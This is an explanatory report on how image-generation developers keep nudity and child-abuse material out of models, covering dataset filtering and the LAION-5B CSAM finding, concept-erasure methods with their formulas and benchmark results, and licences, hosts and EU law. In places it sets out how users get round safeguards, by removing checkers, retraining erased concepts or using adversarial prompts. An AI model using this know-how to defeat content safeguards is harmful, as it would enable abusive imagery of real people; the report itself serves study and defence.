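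Not everyone was angry, and one Reddit user thought the arrangement suited both sides because Stability AI would have fewer legal problems and the community could add back what it wanted. Mostaque's own defence was similar. The comment also shows that some users expected the filter to be only a limited barrier, and Whiddington predicted that third parties would soon release versions without the restrictions. The Algorithmic Bridge was less sure that ordinary users could reverse everything, because retraining the text encoder is expensive.

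Another complaint was that version 2.0 drew people in general less well than before, and here the company agreed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get similar results. The new data had improved images of buildings, interiors, landscapes and wildlife. The company said that it had responded to users by making the filter less aggressive, which reduced false positives, and that version 2.1 drew anatomy and hands better.

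This admission deserves some weight because a company gains little by announcing that its filter removed too many harmless pictures. The reported improvement in version 2.1 is weaker evidence because it comes from a product announcement that gives no measurements.

Stability AI also said that the looser filter still removed adult content, which probably overstates its effect. When LAION produced a cleaned version of its list in 2024, it looked at samples and chose a score of 0.45 as the cutoff that would remove most NSFW images. Stability AI's threshold of 0.98 must let through many images that LAION's would remove. Within weeks of Mostaque's statement that either children or sexual content had to be removed, his company was training on data that still included children and, in all likelihood, a fair amount of nudity. Loosening the filter made the model more useful but weakened the argument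 that had justified filtering.

### The new text encoder

Version 2.0 also stopped responding to the names of many artists. Users had often added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy illustrator who had publicly objected to the copying of artists' styles, to their prompts, and the phrase stopped working. Many assumed that Stability AI had filtered out the artists along with the nudes. The Algorithmic Bridge gave a different explanation, that the pictures were still in the data but the company had removed the artists' names from the captions.

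Mostaque denied that the company had removed artists or blocked their names, and attributed the change to the text encoder. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, made the same distinction, attributing the loss of sexual images to data cleaning and the loss of artists and celebrities to how the new version encodes its input.

The explanation makes sense given how the model works. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP as its text encoder, while version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. The denoising network receives only the encoder's embeddings of Rutkowski's name. Those embeddings carry much information about his style only if the encoder was trained on many of his pictures with his name attached. Without that information, the network may fail to connect the name with his pictures, even if they were in its own training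 data. According to Mostaque, OpenAI's data contained a great many artists and celebrities, and LAION's did not.

He had an interest in this account, because a company that deliberately removes artists comes close to admitting that it had a copyright problem. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that legal worries played a part. Stability AI also announced that version 2.1 was much better at various art styles than version 2.0, although both use the same encoder. If the encoder were the whole explanation, more training with the same one should have helped less. But "art styles" may refer to watercolour or art deco rather than named living painters, and Stability AI listed three differences between the versions (more data, more training and looser filtering) without testing them separately.

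The filter very probably caused much of the trouble with people, and the encoder most of the trouble with artists' names. How much each contributed to the other losses is unknown. Most of the loss of Rutkowski's style should therefore not be counted as a drawback of data filtering. The 2022 filter is also poor evidence that filtering protects artists, since it wasn't aimed at them.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

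A similar dispute followed Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Users posted generated pictures of people lying on grass with tangled limbs and malformed hands. Many blamed the filter, arguing that a model needs training images of unclothed bodies to learn anatomy. This is plausible, since art students draw nudes for the same reason and Stability AI's researchers had reported filtering explicit content from the training data. When the company released version 3.5 that October, it conceded that Medium had not fully met its standards or users' expectations, but did not name the filter as the cause.

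The pictures showed that the model often failed at bodies in certain poses, but they could not show why. Medium differed from its predecessors in its architecture, text encoders and training data, and Stability AI did not publish an otherwise identical model trained without the filter, which a fair test would need.

The two complaints also concern different problems. In version 2.0, by the company's account, the filter removed too many pictures of clothed people because the classifier wrongly flagged them. A better classifier or threshold would fix that. The theory about Medium is that its anatomy got worse because the filter removed nudes, as intended. If that is true, improving the classifier wouldn't help, and the developer would have to choose between good anatomy and a model without nudity. The experience with version 2.0 makes it reasonable to suspect that filtering caused the problems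 in 2024, but it isn't evidence that removing actual nudes harms anatomy.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Until December 2023, developers had mostly argued about lawful images. That month, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of instances of known CSAM in LAION-5B. The material came from a wide range of sites, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

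Thiel worked mainly with hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, and anyone with access to such a list can check a collection for matches without looking at the pictures. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, calculates a hash that stays similar when someone resizes or slightly edits the image. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to those already found, and outside organisations verified many of the new candidates. The researchers themselves did not view the abuse images.

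LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It had developed filters for illegal content before the original release, but they had evidently missed some. 404 Media recalled an earlier chat message saying that the project had tried to remove such material but couldn't guarantee that it had removed all of it.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its list with more than 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million. They included 1,008 that Thiel had found were live, and LAION thinks that most of the others no longer worked. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but this is true only for images that the organisations already knew about in July 2024, because a hash list can't be used to find an abuse image that nobody has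 reported.

LAION also removed many harmless links, partly so that comparing the old and new datasets wouldn't guide people to abuse images. The less restricted of its two new versions drops about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. The stricter version drops everything above 0.45, about 176 million entries or 3 percent of the original. People who hold an old copy can compare it with a new one and delete whatever is missing, without learning which few of the missing links were illegal.

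LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99. The filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI set at a threshold of 0.1 to remove pornography, would therefore also have removed nearly all of this CSAM, a year before anyone identified it. Even a threshold of 0.98 would have removed most of it. But Thiel also supplied hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95, and he may have been more likely to find images that classifiers rate as unsafe, because classifiers were among his search methods. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and advised anyone who builds a dataset from the web to use hash lists as well.

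It is harder to say how much these images affected what the models can draw. The Stanford researchers thought the images probably had an influence, and Fortune (2023) reported their concern that some victims appeared repeatedly. But the training data had only a couple of thousand such links among billions, and it had plenty of lawful pictures of children and of adult sex. Most of the models' ability to produce abuse images seems more likely to come from combining the two. If so, removing known CSAM would do little to prevent new abuse images. There is still reason to remove it, whatever its effect on the model, because the pictures record crimes against real children, and Thorn argues that training on them exploits those children again.

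Cleaning the list also did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. His main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a lightly filtered model that the company Runway had released in October 2022. Runway removed it from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement and described this as a planned retirement of old research models. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, had asked the company why the model was still available. Thorn found that other platforms still offered it after the removal.

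Offenders mostly use derivatives of version 1.5 that hobbyists have trained further on adult pornography. Thorn therefore thinks better filtering of the original would likely have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had been equally careful. It still calls the developer's filtering crucial, but not sufficient on its own.

### Safety by Design

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, tried to make these lessons common practice. They had formed a working group of AI companies in July 2023, before the Stanford finding. In April 2024 ten companies, including Stability AI, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the model-sharing site Civitai, signed a set of commitments called Safety by Design. Invoke, which makes image generation software, joined that July. Hugging Face helped write the accompanying paper, but Thorn does not list it among the eleven signatories.

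The commitments in Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) cover the development, release and maintenance of a model, and the first concerns training data. It calls for developers to detect and remove CSAM and report confirmed cases to the authorities. It also calls for them to "address the risk" of having children and adult sexual content in the same training data, but doesn't specify how. A company can remove CSAM without losing anything it wants, but separating children from adult content means giving up one of them.

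The first annual progress report, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (October 2025), says that leading companies had filtered multiple training datasets for CSAM and other abusive material. The companies supplied this information themselves and Thorn did not verify it, so it is better evidence that filtering took place than that it worked. The report's lessons are more informative because they are less flattering to the companies. Ordinary filters for adult content can miss signs specific to child abuse, so developers need specialised tools and expert review. Removing CSAM isn't enough, because models can still combine lawful material to produce it, and more companies need a plan for that. The report also concludes that companies should clean the data for models with published weights as carefully as they do for closed models.

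By 2026 the commitments had influenced rules elsewhere but remained voluntary. Thorn says its advice helped secure a requirement in the European Union's code of practice that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data. In September 2025 a working group of the IEEE, a technical standards body, voted to put a draft based on Safety by Design to a ballot. The reporting schedule is looser than some signatories first envisaged. Invoke promised a report every three months when it joined, while Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* promises one a year from 2025.

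Stability AI says on its safety page that it applies robust filters to the training data of Stable Diffusion versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". This excludes version 1.5, which came from Runway. Outsiders can test whether the covered versions generate nudity, but they mostly have to trust that the company removed CSAM from the training data.

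## The case for erasing concepts from trained weights

A developer who filters the training data has to decide what to leave out before training the model. But an artist may object a year later, or testers may find that the model can draw something nobody thought to exclude. Stability AI used some extra training to restore images it had filtered out of Stable Diffusion 2, but removing something by filtering generally means retraining the model from scratch. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023).

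Concept erasure avoids this because the developer changes the finished model. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed four methods on one consumer graphics card. The methods took from about a second to about an hour.

Erasing a concept is fast enough that a developer can respond to individual complaints. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from the view that every creator should be able to withdraw from a model at any time. No company would retrain a large model for each request, but it might well spend the five minutes per concept that their method needs.

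An erased model also needs no separate program to enforce the restriction, so a user can't get around it by deleting a few lines of code. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that even someone who has the weights can't circumvent the erasure. Kumari and colleagues conceded in the same year that such a person can put the concept back, which is more credible because it agrees with what Casper and colleagues report about fine-tuning in general. A better defense of erasure is that it makes misuse take more work, since the user has to collect images and train a model rather than make a small change to the code.

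Erasure also lets researchers compare the same model before and after the change, so they know that any difference comes from the erasure. Nobody outside Stability AI had such a pair of models when users argued about the tangled limbs in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images.

### Training against the model's own guess

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It requires the concept's name but no pictures, because the training material comes from what the model has already learned about the concept. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other.

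1. The copy in training produces a partly denoised picture of the concept.
2. The frozen copy guesses the noise in that picture twice, once with the concept as its prompt and once with an empty prompt.
3. The program combines the two guesses into a target.
4. The program adjusts the copy in training so that its own guess, with the concept as its prompt, moves towards the target.

The target is the guidance formula from the first section with the sign reversed:

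target = empty guess − η × (concept guess − empty guess)

η (eta) is the strength of the erasure. Suppose the empty guess for one cell of the grid is 0.2, the concept guess is 0.5 and η is 1. The target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Before training, the word "nudity" moved the guess 0.3 above the empty guess, but after training it moves it 0.3 below, so the model steers away from nudity when the prompt asks for it. If η were 3, the target would be −0.7.

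The formula comes from an aim stated in probabilities. The new model should produce a picture *x* with a probability proportional to

P(*x*) / P(concept | *x*)^η

where P(*x*) is the old model's probability of producing the picture, and P(concept | *x*) is the probability that the picture shows the concept. Take two pictures that the old model was equally likely to produce, one with a 0.9 probability of showing the concept and one with 0.1. With η at 1, the new model should favour the second by 9 to 1. With η at 3, it should favour it by 729 to 1. Real training only approximates this, but it explains why a higher strength removes more and also why it disturbs pictures that resemble the concept only slightly.

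The developer must also choose which weights to train. Training only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt enters the denoising network (a version called ESD-x), mostly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits erasing an artist's style. Nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues erase it by training the network's other weights (ESD-u). When they used this broader version on Van Gogh, it also removed traces of his style from pictures in other painters' styles.

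In a test of the narrow version, thirteen participants saw five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. Genuine works by the same artist averaged 3.85. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for genuine works by a similar human artist. After erasure, the imitations averaged 1.12. The study was small, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

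Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. The researchers erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and had an image classifier judge the results. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 percent of pictures, down from 78.2 percent. It still recognised churches in 54.2 percent, because the model had mostly learned to leave off the crosses. Erasing one object also made the other nine less recognisable, lowering their average recognition rate from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasing the French horn almost eliminated French horns but lowered the average for the other nine objects to 49.4 percent.

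### Mapping a concept to a harmless substitute

ESD moves the model away from a concept without specifying what it should draw instead. In Kumari and colleagues' method, the developer chooses a substitute, called an anchor. The anchor for Van Gogh's style is paintings in general, and for Grumpy Cat, a cat known from internet jokes, it is a cat.

The program first generates about 1,000 pictures from 200 prompts for the anchor, such as "photo of a cat". It adds noise to each picture and has the model guess the noise twice, once with the original prompt and once with "cat" changed to "Grumpy Cat". The training target is then very simple:

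target for "Grumpy Cat" = guess for "cat"

If the guess for one cell is 0.5 with "Grumpy Cat" and 0.3 with "cat", the substitute method sets the target to 0.3, the guess for an ordinary cat. ESD would push the guess past the guess for an empty prompt. The program also keeps training the model on ordinary cats with ordinary prompts, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and changing how the model handles one could otherwise spoil how it handles the other.

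A more obvious approach is to train the model to do as badly as possible on pictures of the unwanted concept. Kumari and colleagues tried this and found that the longer they trained, the more the generated pictures turned to noise, and the damage spread to related concepts.

They also used their method on eight training images that the model had memorised and could reproduce almost exactly. For these images' prompts, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1 percent to 0.3 percent. This may be the most useful result for a company worried about copyright, since the law protects particular works more clearly than styles.

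The erasure depends more on the words in a prompt than on what the picture shows. After the researchers had erased the concept "Van Gogh", the model could still produce his *Starry Night* when a prompt used the painting's title. They fixed this by erasing the title too, but a developer can do this only for titles they think of. Pictures in the style of Monet also got slightly worse.

### Solving for the new weights

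Both of these methods change the weights in many small steps. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2024) instead calculate the new weights directly. Their method, UCE, changes only two kinds of weight matrix in the cross-attention layers. The first helps determine which patches of the picture a word applies to, and the second determines what the word contributes there. Each matrix *W* multiplies a word's embedding *c*, and the layer uses the result, *Wc*.

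The developer writes one list of concepts to erase, each with a substitute, and another list of concepts to keep. UCE then looks for the table *W* that minimises this sum:

Σ (over concepts to erase) ‖*Wc* − *W*ₒₗ𝒹*c*\*‖² + Σ (over concepts to keep) ‖*Wc* − *W*ₒₗ𝒹*c*‖²

*W*ₒₗ𝒹 is the original table and *c*\* is the embedding of the substitute. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so each term is a squared error. An erased concept should produce what its substitute used to, and a kept concept should produce what it always did. The substitute might be "art" for an artist, and it is an empty prompt for nudity. One matrix calculation can find the minimum of this sum of squares, so the method needs no training.

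As a toy example, suppose each embedding has two numbers and the old table is (3, 1), so that an embedding (*x*, *y*) produces 3*x* + *y*. The developer wants to erase (1, 0), which produces 3, by giving it the same output as (0, 1), which produces 1 and should stay unchanged. The new table (1, 1) does this perfectly, since both embeddings now produce 1.

But the edit also changes a related concept, (1, 1), which is on neither list. It used to produce 4 and now produces 2. If the developer adds it to the list to keep, no table can satisfy all three demands, and the best compromise is (5/3, 5/3). The erased concept then produces about 1.67 instead of 1, so it is only partly erased, and the related concept produces about 3.33 instead of 4, so it is still weakened. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room to satisfy every demand, but similar concepts have similar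 embeddings, so the same conflict arises.

Image quality also depends on how many concepts are erased. Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some from the model and kept the rest. They measured the quality of everyday pictures by FID, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike. Against real photographs, the original model scored 14.5 and the model with 100 artists erased scored 15.1. With 500 erased, the score was 72.4 and pictures no longer matched their prompts well. A developer could therefore erase a hundred artists who asked for it, but probably not a whole profession.

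RECE, by Gong and colleagues, builds on UCE. They found that UCE dealt with the word "nudity" but left other embeddings that could still produce nude pictures. RECE calculates which embedding now best represents the erased concept, erases it too, and repeats. When it calculates the new embedding *c*′, it adds a penalty, λ‖*c*′‖², where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps *c*′ short so that erasing it changes the weights less and does less damage to unrelated concepts. The researchers stop after a few rounds, when the calculated embedding no longer produces nudity and erasing it further only harms ordinary pictures. The process took 3.4 seconds and changed 2.23 percent of the denoising network's weights.

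### Steering without changing the weights

A developer can get a similar effect during generation. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, have the network make a third guess at every step, using a description of unwanted content as the prompt:

final guess = empty guess + α × (prompted guess − empty guess − correction)

correction = μ × (unsafe guess − empty guess)

The weight μ is zero wherever the user's prompt isn't leading towards the unwanted content, so most of a harmless picture stays the same. In the first section's example, the empty guess was 0.2, the prompted guess was 0.3 and α was 5, which gave a final guess of 0.7. If the unsafe guess is 0.4 and μ is 1, the correction is 0.2 and the final guess becomes 0.2 + 5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.3.

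This steering has some of the advantages of a separate checker. The standard description of unwanted content has twenty terms, from nudity to weapons and drug use, and anyone who runs the software can edit it. Schramowski and colleagues propose four strengths of steering, because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different ones. The steering starts only after several steps, which preserves the image's general composition, so the user gets an altered picture instead of a black square.

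Users can bypass Safe Latent Diffusion, as they can the safety checker, by running the same weights without it. Gong and colleagues leave it out of their timings because it doesn't modify the model.

Schramowski and colleagues also published Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a test set that later researchers adopted. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users had written for image generators, covering sexual content, violence, self-harm and other disturbing subjects. Many look harmless, but Stable Diffusion sometimes produces explicit pictures from them. The test therefore mainly measures what happens to ordinary users, and is less useful for judging how well a restriction withstands people determined to get around it.

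In one example of such accidents, researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of bodies from 50 countries, specifying only the country. On average, 35 percent of the pictures showed explicit nudity, but for Japan more than 75 percent did. This gives some support to the old complaint that the 2022 checker blocked harmless requests for pictures of Asian women. In some of those cases, the generator may have produced a nude.

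### Removing nudity

An erasure succeeds if the model can no longer generate the target concept, even when a prompt describes it in other words, and everything else still works. Most early papers focused on whether the target was gone and on general image quality.

Gong and colleagues tested several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating one picture for each of the 4,703 prompts. The NudeNet software then counted exposed body parts. Its count includes feet, armpits and bellies, which made up more than half of its detections for the original model, so the table also gives the count without them. The last column is the FID between each model's everyday pictures and the original model's. A low value means the restriction changed little else.

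| Method | All exposed parts | Breasts, genitals and buttocks | Change to everyday pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 646 | 304 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium strength | 354 | 132 | 2.60 |
| UCE | 186 | 75 | 1.82 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 33 | 3.73 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 95 | 30 | 7.87 |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | 2.82 |

All four erasure methods removed more nudity than steering at medium strength. UCE changed everyday pictures least but also removed the least nudity. The substitute method removed far more but changed everyday pictures most, when applied to all the weights of the denoising network, one of the options its inventors offer. RECE looks best overall, but Gong and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also developed it.

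In their own test on the same prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from the original model and 134 after ESD. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data, produced 417. An hour of further training therefore removed more visible nudity than filtering the data and training a full model on it, but these counts don't show which model would be easier to retrain to produce nudity.

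Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. ESD's developers reported that it reduced nudity by 83 percent, and Gong and colleagues, at a different university, measured 81 percent. The UCE paper, which shares three of ESD's four authors, gave ESD's reduction as 64 percent. UCE reduced nudity by 49 percent in its own paper and by 71 percent in Gong and colleagues' test. All three papers used the same prompts and the same detector, so the differences probably come from settings and ways of counting. Gong and colleagues' test confirms that both methods remove a good deal of nudity, but a ten-point gap between figures from two papers is weak evidence that one method works better.

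Increasing ESD's erasure strength, η, removes more nudity but also reduces recognition of ordinary objects. With η at 1, ESD removed 83 percent of nudity and reduced recognition by 7 percent. At 3 the figures were 88 and 14 percent, and at 10 they were 92 and 34 percent. Going from 83 to 92 percent erasure therefore reduced recognition far more than reaching 83 percent did.

The word used to name a concept limits what the method erases. When Gong and colleagues prompted the original model 60 times with the single word "nudity", NudeNet found 89 exposed female body parts and one exposed male part. A method that erases what the model associates with this word will mostly erase naked women. UCE cut exposed female parts by 82 percent and male parts by 52 percent. RECE cut both further but showed the same imbalance. Once someone notices the problem, a developer can add other terms to the list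 of concepts to erase.

These counts are weak evidence of how well RECE holds up against hostile users. On prompts that researchers built to bring nudity back, it failed about 48 percent of the time on average.

### Damage to related concepts

General quality scores can miss much of the damage, because they are based on everyday pictures that have little to do with the erased concept. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests concepts related to the erased one. In one experiment, the researchers erased "cat" with three methods and asked each model for cats under other names, other feline animals, and unrelated things. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP recognised as the thing requested. Receler is another erasure method.

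| Model | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British Shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 38 | 47 | 75 | 94 | 42 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 56 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 68 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 15 |

A perfect method would have zeros in the first four columns and leave the last three unchanged, and none of these methods comes close. Receler removed cats under every name but also removed most lynxes, tigers and panthers. UCE spared more of the wild animals, but it still drew a recognisable cat almost half the time and a kitten nearly three times in four. ESD cut panthers by half but hardly changed tigers, and it's difficult to see how a developer could have predicted that difference.

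All three models still drew houses and hot-air balloons perfectly, so testing only these would have revealed no side effects. UCE also did worse here than in its own paper, where erasing objects such as petrol pumps and parachutes did not make the model worse at drawing the others. That test was easier because its objects have little in common with one another.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with combinations of words. In its example, a model with "car" erased could still draw a red car, while erasing "red car" affected red buses. The study also looks at attribute leakage, in which features of an erased concept appear where they don't belong. It found that erasing the varieties of a concept one after another worked better than erasing them all at once or erasing only the general term.

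Concepts that a model draws poorly seem especially vulnerable when other concepts are erased. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) maps how erasing one concept affects many others. Before any erasure, the model drew oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) correctly only about 60 percent of the time, and both got worse whichever other concept the researchers erased. If this holds generally, erasure will do the most harm to rare subjects, which testers are least likely to check.

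*CRCE* (2025) attributes part of the problem to ESD's design, which concentrates on the target and ignores which concepts are close to it. UCE's list of concepts to keep is one remedy, though someone has to write the list. A better list can't entirely remove the conflict between keeping side effects small and resisting prompts designed to recover the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found this tension when they tested several methods in different ways in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*

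How much damage is acceptable depends on the harm. For one painter's style, a narrow erasure is clearly better, because other painters have an interest in staying in the model and a few missed imitations do limited injury. A developer who mainly fears abuse images of children has reason to erase nudity broadly and accept the losses. By analogy with the cats, an erasure that covers every description of a naked body probably affects swimmers and anatomical drawings too. The anatomy teacher is then no better off than under a strict data filter, unless the developer also publishes the original model, which would defeat the purpose of the erasure in an open release.

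### Newer image models

The nudity counts come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and much of the field still compares new methods with ones from that period. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD, UCE, RECE and the substitute method as comparisons. It examines how each new erasure can disturb earlier ones, a problem that any company with a steady stream of requests would face. Protecting against interference takes extra computation. In the study, the substitute method gets 100 training steps per concept, while a 2026 version with a safeguard for other concepts gets 2,000, or 1,000 for a style.

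Many recent generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which each number in the grid should move on its way from noise to picture. ESD's arithmetic also works with velocities in place of noise predictions. The developer still trains the model towards a target on the opposite side of the empty prediction from the concept's prediction. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes one adapted version that adds a penalty for using the word for the erased concept when forming the picture.

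Researchers have also developed new erasure methods for these models. *FlowErase-OPD* removes several concepts together by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) rewards outputs that score well instead of training the model to match a fixed target. A third method, DVE, needs no training and treats a concept as a direction in the velocities, which the developer can subtract. If the subtraction happens while the picture forms, a user can skip it, as with Safe Latent Diffusion.

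The text encoder may cause more difficulty than the change from noise to velocity. UCE and RECE were designed for models in which a concept has a fairly compact CLIP embedding. Flux 2 encodes prompts with a large language model, which can presumably recognise the same idea in many more phrasings. That should make it harder to cover every paraphrase by editing a short list of embeddings, but the better encoder might instead group the paraphrases together and make the job easier.

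### What developers do

Companies that publish image models describe something close to erasure by fine-tuning, usually under a different name. According to Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, staff and outside experts try to make a model produce harmful pictures before its release (red-teaming). If they find a harmful capability, the company trains the model further to remove it. The company also uses "safety LoRAs", small sets of added parameters. A developer can merge these into the published weights or supply them as a separate file, which users can leave out.

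Testers are not allowed to generate CSAM, so Stability AI prompts its models for adult nudity and sexual activity and treats the results as an indicator of CSAM risk. Such content is one of the two kinds that a model can combine into abuse images. The company reports that it tested all its models this way and that none had problems related to CSAM.

The figure doesn't show whether the further training removed anything. If no model had a problem at the time of the count, the training may have already removed it or there may have been nothing to remove, and Stability AI gives no numbers from before and after. The models may also still produce nudity, since the company decides what counts as a problem. Given the researchers' results, it would help to know how often the models still produce nudity on a public set of prompts, how often they do so for indirect descriptions, and how well they draw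 clothed bodies.

The last of these might have helped with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Users blamed data filtering for the misshapen people in its images. Safety training before release is another possible cause, because erasing one concept damages related concepts. Nobody has published a test that separates the two causes.

A British police unit that investigates online child abuse, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, took part in red-teaming Stable Diffusion 3 before its release, and the testers could not generate CSAM. This is better evidence than the company's own tests, because a specialised police unit has relevant experience and no commercial interest in the result. But the account comes from Stability AI and does not give the number of attempts or the methods. It also covers only the model as released, not versions that users later trained further.

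Black Forest Labs, whose founders include several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, likewise follows data filtering with further training to suppress unsafe output in its FLUX models. Anyone can download an open FLUX model, run the 4,703 prompts and count the unsafe images. But they would also need the model from before that training to measure how much the suppression achieved and what else it damaged. A company that suppresses an ability for safety reasons can't reasonably publish a version that still has it.

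## The case for relying on hosts, licences and law

People who download a model can train an erased concept back in, just as they can switch off a safety checker or train the model on pictures that a data filter left out. If users can change every part of an open model, the argument goes, restrictions should come from those who can still enforce them. A host can suspend an account or tighten a filter at any time, and a regulator can fine a company years after it published a model.

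Hosts and courts can also find out whether a woman agreed to a nude picture of her, which no safety checker can do. A host can ask for proof of her consent, and a court can hear her evidence. Rules about how people use a model also do not damage it, so an anatomy teacher can still use it to draw bodies.

People who make this case disagree about whether developers should publish weights. Some accept open release and want to regulate hosting, distribution and use. Others conclude that companies should offer some models only as a service, because rules that apply after publication come too late.

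### Licences

The licence of the first Stable Diffusion prohibits unlawful, exploitative or misleading use, as Stability AI told Congress in 2023. It also reserves the developer's right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise". Remote restriction is mostly theoretical, since a downloaded copy runs without any connection to the developer.

Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open FLUX.2 model, and its non-commercial licence requires users to run them or review the pictures themselves. Removing the filters is as easy as it was in 2022, but doing so without reviewing the pictures now breaches the licence. A company with a registered address and customers has reason to avoid a breach, but someone making fake nudes at home probably doesn't, especially in a country where making them is already a crime.

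A licence also does little to help victims, because they generally can't enforce an agreement between the developer and the user. The developer can enforce it, but suing one user would bring in little money.

### Sharing sites and withdrawal

Sites that host models can decide which ones to carry and who may download them. Civitai stopped allowing models of real people in May 2025, partly because payment companies demanded it. A rule like this makes such models harder to find for people who lack the skill or patience to train their own, though it doesn't stop others from training them. It also works on fine-tuned models, which the original developer never sees.

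Sites and developers can also withdraw a model after publishing it. When Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, other platforms continued to offer it. Runway had little legal power to stop them, because the licence irrevocably allows anyone to copy and redistribute the model as long as they pass on its restrictions on use. People had also been downloading the model for almost two years, so the withdrawal did little more than remove the official source and disrupt software that fetched the file from there. Withdrawal is therefore most useful soon after release, when few people have a copy, but testers have then had the least time to find problems that would justify it.

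### Removing a safeguard with permission

A company that runs a model on its own servers can let some customers remove a restriction and refuse others. Stability AI's *Custom Safeguards / Request to Disable Default Safeguards* explains how a customer of the company's hosted service can have the default filters turned off. The customer has to describe how it prevents illegal or inappropriate content and provide evidence that this works, such as case studies, demonstrations or certifications. If Stability AI approves the application, the customer signs an agreement accepting responsibility for moderating what it generates.

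This keeps much of the flexibility that people liked in a separate checker, but somebody has to examine the customer's reasons first. Anyone who downloaded the 2022 checker could remove it without giving a reason.

The quality of the review matters, but outsiders can't judge it. Stability AI doesn't publish the number of applications it approves, and the procedure mentions no later check on approved customers. A certificate may also show that a company has a moderation policy but not how many bad pictures get through. The requirements suit businesses better than individuals. A painter who wants to generate nudes for her own reference has no moderation department to describe, so she would probably find an open model more convenient.

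### The European ban

Until recently, most law in this area concerned pictures and the people who made or shared them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) goes further by banning certain AI systems. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

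The ban covers systems that generate or alter two kinds of material. One is CSAM. The other is realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service, breaks the rule in either of two cases:

1. The system's purpose is to produce such material.
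2. The system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A website that advertises undressing people in photographs falls under the first case, and general image models fall under the second. An explanatory recital to the regulation lists examples of suitable measures for the second case, such as data cleaning, training a model to refuse, checks on prompts and outputs, and limits on use. These cover most of the places for a restriction described in the first section of this report, and the legislators did not require any particular one. The measures must work, including against foreseeable attempts to get round them that need no significant technical modification.

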